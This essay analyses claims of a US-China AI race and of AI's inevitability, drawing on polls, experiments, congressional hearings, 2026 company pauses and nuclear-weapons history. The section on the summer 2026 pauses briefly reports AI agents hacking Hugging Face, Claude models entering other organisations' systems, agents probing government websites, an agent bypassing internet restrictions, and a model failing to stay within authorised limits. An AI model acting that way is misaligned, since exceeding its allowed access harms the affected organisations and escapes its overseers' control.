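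Abiri's third argument is the strongest. He orders the dangers by how soon they might arrive: cyberattacks and mass disinformation, then biological weapons, then systems that nobody can control. An unregulated American model could help America's enemies carry out cyberattacks, spread disinformation or make biological weapons, and its makers could lose control of it whichever country led in AI. American rules don't bind Chinese companies, however. In September 2026 Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted JPMorgan's judgement that recent Chinese models had come close to the American frontier while remaining free to download. If such a model could help someone make a pathogen, testing American models would not prevent it. But some rules work whichever model a criminal uses. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers are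 ordering, and a country that gave up such checks to win the AI race would become less safe without developing AI any faster.

So the case for deregulation has to be made rule by rule. That is much harder than pointing to China.

### Fatalism in three camps

Industry has no monopoly on fatalism. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared one text from each of three camps:

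- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears that AI will wipe out humanity.
- The investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to accelerate technology.
- The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm that AI does to marginalised people now.

One analysis compared how texts by MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR describe the future, the social order, the role of technology and people's power to change course, and concluded that all three are deterministic. MIRI treats catastrophe as almost certain without a global halt. Andreessen sees free markets as the only route to prosperity, and DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities gain power over research.

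Oldenburg and Papyshev also write that some critics think AI's harms are so deeply rooted that governing it is futile. This claim comes from their review of earlier scholarship, not their analysis of DAIR's text. They add that the same school of thought favours regulation and has informed the European Union's AI Act. DAIR itself takes nearly the opposite view to futility, insisting that communities can refuse to build a harmful system.

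Oldenburg and Papyshev stretch the word "deterministic" too far. MIRI predicts disaster unless governments act, which gives governments a reason to act. A deterministic prediction, that disaster will come whatever governments do, would give them a reason to give up. Three texts are also too few to show how common these attitudes are, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers. They cite a broader study by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all present AI as inevitable. Bareis and Katzenbach think this creates a "lock-in", because governments that have invested because of such a promise then need it to come true.

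### What a motive can show

An executive who profits from a claim may sincerely believe it, and the claim may be true, so the profit alone is not a reason to dismiss it. The speaker's interest does affect how much a listener can learn from hearing the claim. An example with invented numbers can illustrate the size of this effect.

Suppose a senator thinks there is a 30% chance that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence. She consults an independent expert, who would say China is racing 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. If the expert says it is, her estimate should rise to 63%. Now suppose she hears it instead from an executive who wants a subsidy, and who would say it 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. Her estimate should rise only to 31%. She has learned almost nothing from him, but his motive is no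 reason to go below 30%. She would learn far more from a statement that went against the speaker's interests, such as Nvidia asking for tighter export controls or a military supplier telling her that China was behind.

It can be hard to tell whether people make a claim because they believe it or because they gain from it. Shortly after publishing his 2024 essay on the AI race, Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and is now said to manage over $1.5 billion. He gains if governments follow his advice to build more of these. But people seldom invest in growth they don't expect, so the fund is also some evidence that he believed what he wrote about AI's growth, though not that he was right about China.

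People who want to slow AI down also have interests. After Amodei's essay of September 2026, Qi interviewed several Chinese commentators for the state-run *Global Times*. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that a leading company naturally wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that "No company will actually slow down." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the warnings a "face-saving excuse" for firms whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. They had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei combined his call for a slowdown with a request for tighter chip controls on China and a crackdown on Chinese companies that copy American models. A slowdown on those terms would help preserve the American lead.

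The Chinese government wants the chip controls lifted, so what its newspapers print about them deserves as much scepticism as Nvidia's complaints. Ma's prediction is more useful than his account of motives, because outsiders could test it by checking whether American companies delay training runs they could afford. AI Now similarly accuses people who warn of human extinction of making AI look all-powerful and so helping the industry attract money. Transformer, which criticises the race claim, discloses that its main funder once gave OpenAI $30 million and supported research centres that shaped the Biden administration's chip policy.

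Showing that someone made a claim for advantage requires evidence about the speaker, not just a list of what he stood to gain. The best evidence would be private messages in which he doubted what he said in public. It would also count against him if he could not support the claim when asked, or if he dropped it as soon as it stopped being useful, even though nothing had changed in China.

The best-known accusation of this kind concerns Sam Altman. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, he told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. He failed to convince at least one official, who later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". That is plausible, since Altman asked for money in the same conversation. But this is one official's opinion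 of his motives, and China did publish a national AI plan that year, so Altman may have exaggerated something real. The official's notes, or whatever Altman had read before the meeting, could show whether he believed his claim.

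## Do these claims change what citizens, lawmakers and companies do?

At least one intelligence official who heard Altman's warning about China took it for a sales pitch. A claim can be self-fulfilling only if people believe it and act on it. Researchers have tested messages about AI on many thousands of citizens. The evidence on lawmakers is thinner and comes mostly from their public statements. The events of 2026 gave several companies reason to hold back while nothing required their rivals to do the same.

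### Racing and cooperating at the same time

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published an early experiment on the race claim in 2019, years before most people had used a chatbot. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes what they did with a sample of 2,000 Americans. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more, and each of the other three read a short news article:

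- A senior official of the National Security Council said that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave the same warning and said that AI should serve all people.

Participants then rated two statements, one in favor of more military AI even if that made the arms race worse, and one in favor of cooperation with China even if that meant losing some U.S. advantages.

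Only Musk's article clearly made a difference. GovAI says it reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, which does not mean that 27% of people changed their minds. Even this result is uncertain, because Hawking warned of the same war without having the same effect, and with three articles and two statements, there were six comparisons. If none of the articles had worked, at least one of six independent comparisons would still have passed the usual 5% significance test about a quarter of the time.

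The official's call to stay ahead of China changed very little. However, the comparison group had also read that a race was beginning, so Zhang and Dafoe could measure only what an article added to that claim. Their result therefore doesn't show that race claims are harmless.

Participants on average agreed weakly with both statements, and those who wanted military investment were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation (the correlation between the two answers was -0.05). GovAI's *Appendix C* reports a correlation of -0.12 among participants who had read Musk's warning, so a few of them may have begun to see the two policies as alternatives.

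Recent polls look contradictory because someone can want the United States to lead in AI and still think safety matters more, just as Zhang and Dafoe's participants could want both weapons and cooperation. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a race for AI dominance. But according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, voters who have to choose between stricter rules and America's lead consistently choose the rules.

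The race claim also gets only moderate support when voters don't know who is making it. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed voters quotations without the speakers' names. They found that 35% agreed and 21% disagreed with David Sacks's demand that the country do everything it could "to help our companies win" and clear away red tape. Far more, 60%, agreed with Pope Leo XIV that builders of AI should cultivate moral discernment. Toscano and Stone work with the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes attempts to stop states from regulating AI. Their study had no comparison group, so it shows how many people agreed with Sacks, but not whether he persuaded any of them.

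Together, these polls make it doubtful that claims about an AI race turn many voters against regulation. If the claims weaken regulation, they probably do so mainly by influencing officials and lawmakers.

### From worry to action

Messages about catastrophe slightly change what people believe about AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. Participants read five headlines about AI wiping out humanity, about harms it already does, or about its benefits, while a comparison group read none. On a scale from 1 to 5, the headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. When participants in the third experiment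 answered on a scale from 1 to 10, the effect was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

Critics had feared that warnings of extinction would distract people from present harms such as bias and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this. People still thought AI more likely to cause such harms than a catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. However, the article is mainly about people's worries, which may not lead them to act.

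In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Warnings about human extinction did worst in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is because people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced.

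Their first explanation, about mortality, doesn't fit their own evidence well. They report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered teenage suicides linked to chatbots. Those stories were about death too, but parents could picture the victim as their own child, which better supports the third explanation, about experience. They also want to mobilise the public themselves. The test only compares messages with one another, so extinction warnings could come last and still do some good.

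In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring action. Late in 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and showed some of them an invented politician's statement about automation and AI. One version promised higher productivity and new jobs, another warned of job losses and worse working conditions, and a third mentioned both. Among people who saw no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The table shows how each statement changed that share.

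| Statement | Change in share wanting intervention | The politician's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | -2.6 points | Promote AI and automation |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | Protect workers from them |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | Do both |

Battiston and colleagues found that pessimistic and balanced statements about jobs made people want more government action, while optimistic statements made them want slightly less. But the balanced and optimistic statements both lowered people's willingness to sign a Change.org petition for government action by about 3 points. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

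Even the pessimistic politician promised to protect workers. None of the three statements said that AI was beyond anyone's control, so the experiment can't show how people respond when they hear about a danger and are told that nothing can be done about it. Pessimism about AI's effects and pessimism about whether it can be governed could easily push people in opposite directions.

The petition also shows that intentions can differ greatly from actions. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign, but about 3% did. Rare actions are hard to study in experiments. A message that lowered the share of signers from 3% to 2% would lose a third of them, but an experimenter would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Even Battiston and colleagues' four groups were smaller than that on average.

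Optimism about AI's effects in areas other than jobs can also reduce support for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) presented AI's effects on the environment as good or bad to a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. People who read the positive version became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI-enabled technology. However, they had read that AI would do good, not that anyone had it under control.

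People who already know the subject seem harder to persuade. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave AI experts short readings on AI safety. The experts became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. If executives and their scientific advisers are like these experts, reading a new argument may not change what they do.

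### When something seems certain

Inevitability claims might also work by reconciling people to something they would otherwise oppose. The psychologists Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost found signs of this in a study published in 2002. Before the 2000 American presidential election, they gave people different estimates of who would win. Partisans on both sides rated a victory for George W. Bush or Al Gore as more desirable when it seemed more likely.

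Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons found in 2012 that complete certainty and near-certainty about a coming restriction could have opposite effects on people's attitudes to it. They told participants that experts wanted lower speed limits in cities. People who read that the government would definitely lower the limits viewed the idea more favourably than a comparison group did. Those who read that it would very probably lower them, with a small chance that it would not, viewed the idea less favourably than the comparison group.

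If people respond to AI in the same way, saying that superintelligence is certain would calm opposition, and calling it 90% likely would provoke it. But most people accept that a government is entitled to set speed limits, and drivers who break them may be fined. People may not feel the same about a technology company's decision. They may also rationalise the arrival of AI and still demand rules about its use.

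Nobody seems to have tested directly whether these claims change what people do. Such a test would tell one group that AI is certain to surpass humans, another that it is very likely to, and a third that people can still prevent it, then count how many in each group wrote to their representative. An informal study of a related question, *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, asked 42 people from a LessWrong channel on Telegram to estimate the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half of them first imagined being president when China achieved an AI breakthrough. Imagining this crisis may have made people more hopeful about cooperation. But with about 21 people in each group, whose answers might typically differ by 25 percentage points, a gap between the groups of less than about 15 points could easily be due to chance.

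### What people think others will do

People who are willing to act on AI might still do nothing because they think nobody else would act. The economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk (2024) found that people underestimate how willing others are to act on climate change. They surveyed almost 130,000 people in 125 countries, and 69% said they would give 1% of their income every month to fight global warming. On average, respondents guessed that only 43% of people in their country would.

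People who expected more others to give were also more willing to give themselves. Suppose someone would pay only if at least half the country did. She would pay if she knew the true figure, 69%, but refuse if she believed the average guess, 43%. Her refusal would then add to the evidence that nobody cares. This is the threshold of belief from the assurance game, applied to a whole country.

The survey asked about willingness, and many people who say they would give money might not do it. The gap would then be smaller than it appears, because people who guessed 43% might have judged their neighbours' behaviour better than the neighbours themselves did. The petition on AI is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

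A similar mistake about AI would matter most if it concerned a rival country. In the seven-country survey of *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. It was a little lower in Germany and Brazil, and lowest, though still considerable, in India and South Africa. An American who assumes that the Chinese public wants AI without rules is therefore probably wrong. But the survey covered only whether AI requires regulation. A Chinese citizen might say yes while thinking of censorship or fraud, and still want China to build the most powerful system in the world.

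### Did witnesses change senators' minds?

Voters who want regulation may have little influence on lawmakers if they care more about other issues. In surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, Trippenbach and colleagues found that the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They argue that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions largely decide it. The beliefs of a few committee members would then matter more.

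Leach studied how those beliefs might form. She examined six hearings that the Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. She sorted passages from the hearings into themes and noted three assumptions that participants seemed to share: that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that nobody could prevent its development, and that American companies were advancing American values by building it.

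One of Leach's examples for the second theme is a metaphor used by both a witness and a senator. Nvidia's William Dally said the genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". Leach presents Booker as using Dally's metaphor, and argues more generally that the industry's logic of inevitability shaped how senators saw their role. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have picked up the phrase from Dally's testimony. He may have heard it from someone else in the industry, or just used a common expression.

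Leach has better evidence of influence on how senators described AI's benefits. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said that OpenAI hoped to build tools that would "one day" help to cure cancer, and admitted that its current systems could not. At the second, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without Altman's qualification. This time the testimony came before the senator's remark, as it must have if it influenced him, and Leach noticed that senators often dropped witnesses' doubts. But Blumenthal could have heard from many other sources that AI might cure cancer.

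Thematic analysis is a good way to find out which ideas people share, but not how they came to share them. Senators help choose their witnesses, and if they prefer people who think as they do, the two groups will agree even if neither has persuaded the other. Leach also coded the hearings alone, so the study can't show how often a second reader would have sorted the passages differently. She was looking for assumptions about progress and for industry-dominated ways of describing AI, which made her more likely to find them. She gives representative examples rather than a count, so a reader can't tell how many senators called AI unstoppable or how many said the opposite.

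To show that the testimony influenced senators, a researcher would need to know what each senator believed beforehand. Old speeches and draft bills might show this. She could then compare senators who heard the testimony with similar senators who did not, and see whether the first group changed their views more. Letters between senators' staff and companies would also help, since much lobbying happens outside hearings.

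Race claims raise the same difficulty. Abiri quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who announced a 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race" by saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not burden developers with European-style rules. Abiri argues that such talk limits what lawmakers try to do at home and reduces international agreements to statements of principle. It may limit some lawmakers, but a senator who dislikes regulation would probably use a different argument to oppose it if China had no AI industry.

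One change in Washington suggests that belief in an AI race with China doesn't settle what officials do. In 2025 the Trump administration appeared to oppose restrictions on AI companies because it wanted them to compete with China. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said was too dangerous to cybersecurity for public release. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that members of the administration then began to say some regulation might be wise, and that an executive order followed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking" about keeping such models away from criminals and terrorists.

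Officials still regarded China as a competitor when they said these things, but they could now see a danger that a lead over China would not remove. Similarly, the suicide stories drew public attention, and AI bills surged after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Such events may influence governments more than any forecast does, although people may take an event more seriously if they have already heard a warning.

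### How players respond to a rival

A company learns about its rivals from what they release, whom they hire and what people say about them. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people respond to a competitor's conduct in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In each round, paired participants chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice added to the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. A game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

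Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. The level of risk made no significant difference, and neither did people's general attitude to risk. They then looked for other patterns and found that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had. In their fullest analyses of 338 participants, an opponent's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 or 1.9, so a player who would otherwise have taken the risk half the time would take it about 65% of the time. Players who were ahead also tended to be more careful, at least when both had just played safely.

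The result fits the idea that people hold back if others do. It needs confirmation, because Fernández Domingos and Han found it only after their main predictions had failed. Unlike in a real AI race, a careless player in the game endangered only himself. The players also saw what their opponents had really done. To test a race claim, an experimenter would have to tell some players, falsely, that their opponent was about to take a risk.

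### A pledge that depends on being ahead

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy so that it would pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

The reasoning resembles a race claim about companies. If Anthropic stopped while its rivals carried on, the most dangerous systems would still be built, possibly by a less careful company. A company that expected its rivals to race would reason this way in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, so the change doesn't show which of the two Anthropic thinks it is playing.

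But promising to pause if others pause is different from promising to pause if one is ahead. Suppose that three companies each promise to pause a dangerous project if the other two do. Once they believe one another, all three can pause. If instead each promises to pause only when it is six months ahead of both the others, the promise can bind only one company at a time. When all three are within six months of each other, it binds nobody, however dangerous their systems are. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes the fewest precautions when the race is close, which is when this kind of promise doesn't apply.

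Several other causes could explain the change equally well. A pause would have lost Anthropic money and customers whatever its rivals did. The company may also have found that it couldn't say clearly which safeguards were adequate, or concluded that a government hostile to regulation would never impose the same duty on others. Minutes of the discussions inside Anthropic might show which of these reasons mattered. If all its main competitors agreed to pause under the same conditions and Anthropic still refused to restore its old promise, that would also be revealing.

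### The pauses of summer 2026

A few months later, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work, even though no law or agreement bound their rivals to do the same. On 18 August, about a month after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. At the end of the month, Anthropic said that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

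Anyone who says that no AI company will ever slow down alone has to explain these pauses. The obvious explanation is that both companies had lost control of their own systems. Chen (2026) notes in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* that by 9 September Anthropic had identified four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during tests. An airline grounds its planes after a crash even if its competitors keep flying, because another crash could ruin it. Even a company in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same. The pauses show that AI companies will hold back when their own systems threaten them directly, but give little evidence that they will do so for a danger that everyone shares.

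The pauses were also short and partial. A company loses much less by pausing one kind of training for two weeks than by losing half a year, particularly if it can keep selling its existing models. Rivals had little time to respond, and nobody knows whether any of them gained from the delay.

More than 1,100 employees then signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and on 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed itself only to the first, the promise that Altman matched. The other two would slow companies down far more, and both depended on others agreeing.

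A promise this easy to make doesn't show whether a company fears holding back alone or only wants credit for caution, and neither does the employees' letter. The letter may have persuaded managers that staff would leave if nothing changed, which would have given them a reason to act whatever rivals did. But the first pauses followed directly from the security incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced theirs before Amodei's essay appeared, so the essay can't have caused them.

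OpenAI stopped work again later in September, saying it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with other uses in which those models could operate tools. The Associated Press linked the decision to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer, while the Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that had bypassed internet restrictions on 20 September. On either account the cause was a security failure rather than a new belief about what rivals would do. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Giving up a release is a bigger sacrifice than making a promise about evaluators, but the company might have had to withdraw an unreliable product in any case.

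### Replies from Washington and Beijing

The day after Amodei's essay, Trump compared critics of AI to "very negative forces", according to a Reuters report that Chen cites. He said that the United States was leading China and that whoever won the race "wins". He also spoke of putting guardrails in place, as did House Speaker Mike Johnson. Trump had used the race claim long before, so his answer doesn't show that it changed his mind about Amodei's proposal, but he could readily use it to reply to a company that was asking to slow down.

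Amodei had partly accepted the claim. According to the same article, he said that democratic countries should slow down only as far as they could while keeping American companies ahead of China. In February Anthropic had made its own pause depend on its lead over competitors, and in September Amodei, its chief executive, applied a similar condition to a country. He was asking Washington to take less risk than critics feared, but he was offering Beijing very little, because China would have to accept second place for as long as the arrangement lasted.

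China's Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI. Chen also quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who said that rules for AI should not become a tool for locking in an existing advantage. A state newspaper published both remarks, and both men have reasons to want the American lead to shrink. Even so, the objection has some force. In the assurance game, each side does best under joint restraint, but a country that would have to stay permanently behind might prefer a race it had some chance of winning.

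Beijing's answer is poor evidence that China would never slow down, because nobody had offered it equal terms. If the United States proposed the same limits for both countries, with inspections, and China refused, that would be better evidence. The two governments could make such an offer at the talks they agreed to hold later that month, although Trump continued to promise that he would not "stifle" AI even as six companies signed a voluntary White House accord.

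## When did belief in a rival's lead drive a weapons programme?

Outsiders do not know what advisers privately tell Trump and Xi about AI, so they can only guess whether talk of a race changes what either government does. The nuclear weapons programmes of the 1940s and 1950s are easier to study because the American and Russian governments have since opened many of their records. Historians can use these to compare what officials believed about a rival with what the rival was actually doing.

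The researchers Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl drew a warning about AI from two of these programmes, the atomic bomb and the "missile gap", in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*. They argued that two generations of leading American experts wrongly thought they were in a race, rushed when they had no need to, and later regretted it. The hydrogen bomb, which they left out, is a harder test of their argument because the rival really was working on the same weapon.

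### The German bomb

Most of the scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb, including Albert Einstein, Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, feared that Nazi Germany would get one first. They knew that chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and that Germany still had excellent physicists, but nobody in Washington knew what Hitler had asked those physicists to build. In 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, his chief science adviser, to make the bomb a top priority. By 1944 the Manhattan Project was using 0.4% of American gross domestic product.

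In June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. His armaments chief Albert Speer and the physicists working on the bomb expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Germany therefore never had the bomb that the Manhattan Project was meant to deter.

Belfield and Ruhl concede that the American scientists were "surely right" to call for a sprint in 1942, given how little they knew. Even if a scientist had put the chance of a German bomb before the end of the war at only one in ten, such a bomb might have lost the war for the Allies, so a project that cost less than 1% of national output was a worthwhile precaution. The scientists therefore had good reason to act on their belief in a German lead, even though it was false.

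Belfield and Ruhl add that better intelligence in 1942 could have reduced the need for the project. But Roosevelt made his decision the year before Hitler made his, so no spy could have reported Hitler's decision in time to influence Roosevelt's. Better intelligence could only have slowed or stopped the project once it was under way.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, British atomic scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany was not going to get a bomb, but they made little effort to alert their American colleagues, who did not accept what they did hear. In late 1944 the Alsos mission, a team of American soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies across Europe looking for German nuclear work, found conclusive proof that Germany would not get a bomb. General Leslie Groves, the director of the Manhattan Project, accepted the finding around the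 beginning of December and tried to limit who heard about it so that the scientists would keep working, according to a comment by his biographer Stan Norris on Wellerstein's (2012) article *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*.

The project continued after the fear that had started it was gone. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, asked to leave when he heard that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Forty years later, in *Rotblat Account*, he gave the reasons his colleagues had offered for staying. Most often they were curious whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some were afraid of damaging their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral qualms and left others to decide how to use their work.

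The security officers forbade Rotblat to tell anyone at Los Alamos why he was leaving. Colleagues who shared his doubts therefore could not learn that he had acted on them, or how many others felt the same.

Rotblat's account of why he left the project may be too simple. His departure, the best known from the project, may not have been due only to the news about Germany. Wellerstein reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues that the British partly pushed him out. Groves was quarrelling with them over French scientists who wanted to go back to Paris and see their former chief, a known Communist. It suited the head of the British team to remove everyone who was not British, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen.

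The fear of a German bomb did not lead Germany to build one. Hitler never started a crash programme, and he had little reason to respond to the American one because it was kept secret. The fear had a larger effect on the Soviet Union. Belfield and Ruhl argue that the Soviets could not have stolen American secrets and built a bomb so quickly without the American sprint. Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. The physicist Niels Bohr was already telling Rotblat that he expected an arms race between East and West. Without the fear of a German bomb, the Americans would probably still have built their own after the war, since the physics was widely known, but both they and the Soviets would have had it later.

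### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). They thought it could use this lead to blackmail other countries, or even destroy American forces in a surprise attack.

They had more evidence than the scientists of 1941. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik that October. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958 American intelligence judged that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by about 1962. But this was an estimate of what Soviet factories could build, and nobody had seen the missiles. The Army and the Navy doubted the higher figures, but other officials sidelined them. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, believed in the gap more than anyone.

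The United States hurried to build ICBMs of its own. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at RAND and believed in the missile gap, later wrote that the National Intelligence Estimate of 1961 put the Soviet Union's ICBMs at exactly four, all at one site, against about forty American ones. The declassified estimate from September of that year gives a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, which is still fewer than the United States had.

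As with the Manhattan Project, the programme continued after the belief had ended. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, but his administration kept building missiles after it learned that the United States was ahead, and the American force levelled off later in the decade at just over 1,000 ICBMs. Fear of a Soviet lead can explain the rush of the late 1950s, but not the missiles that officials ordered when they knew they were ahead. Pressure from the Air Force and Congress, along with a wish to stay ahead, more likely explains those orders.

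Belfield and Ruhl believe that better intelligence could have delayed these missiles, which leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. It could probably have delayed some of them, but the Soviet Union had tested the first ICBM, and no American government would have gone long without ICBMs of its own.

It is harder to say whether the American build-up provoked a Soviet one. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official announced that the United States was far ahead. A year later Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for his weakness in ICBMs. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. An American who had warned in 1958 of a Soviet lead could then have said that he was merely early. He might also have helped to cause that lead, if Soviet leaders were responding to American missiles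 built because of such warnings.

### The hydrogen bomb

President Harry Truman announced on 23 September 1949 that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Within two weeks Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, was urging his colleagues to build a hydrogen bomb. He wrote that an effort as large as the wartime project to build the first atomic bombs was "the way to stay ahead".

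The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer that advised the commission, met at the end of October to consider the idea. They expected the Super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs, and thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. None of the eight members present supported such an effort. Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They argued that building it would not deter the Soviets from doing the same, that the United States could answer a Soviet Super with its atomic bombs, and that it could set an example by holding back.

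The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wrote a separate annex. They called the Super "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. Their proposal didn't require inspectors. They thought the United States could very probably detect another country's test from a distance, as it had just done with the Soviet atomic bomb, and the existing American stockpile was large enough to punish a country that broke the pledge.

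Lilienthal (1949), in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, told Truman that he and two other commissioners opposed building the bomb for the time being, while Gordon Dean and Strauss were in favour. Henry Smyth, one of the three opposed, pointed out that a decision to wait was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead. Dean replied that if the United States renounced the Super in public, it would give the Soviet Union "a potential monopoly". Yet he and Strauss wanted Truman to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first. All five accepted that the Soviets knew the basic ideas and could probably build the bomb about as fast as the Americans.

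On 31 January 1950, Truman decided in a seven-minute meeting to pursue the hydrogen bomb. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, reconstructed the meeting in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books. Truman asked his three advisers, "Can the Russians do it?" They nodded, and he said, "In that case, we have no choice." The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already persuaded him that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and that American restraint would not prevent this.

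He asked what the Soviets could do, not whether they had started or might stop if the United States did. His directive of that day, quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, mentions only a "possible" Soviet thermonuclear capability.

The Soviets had in fact started long before. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* uses Soviet documents to show that spies were reporting on American superbomb work by 1945, and that a small group of theorists began to study the problem in 1946. On 13 March 1948 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet agent in London a detailed description of an American design. A translation reached Stalin on 20 April. On 10 June, sixteen months before Oppenheimer's committee met, the Soviet government ordered its weapons designers to find out whether they could build a hydrogen bomb.

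According to Goncharov, Soviet leaders took the papers as direct evidence that the United States might be about to make major advances. But the papers gave no proof that the bomb's main fuel would burn, and in October 1949 Oppenheimer's committee still found the design too vague to estimate what a Super would cost. The Soviet government had stepped up its programme because it overestimated American progress, as the Americans later did with Soviet missiles. It might have built the weapon anyway, since its physicists had thought of the idea independently in 1945, but it would probably have begun serious work later.

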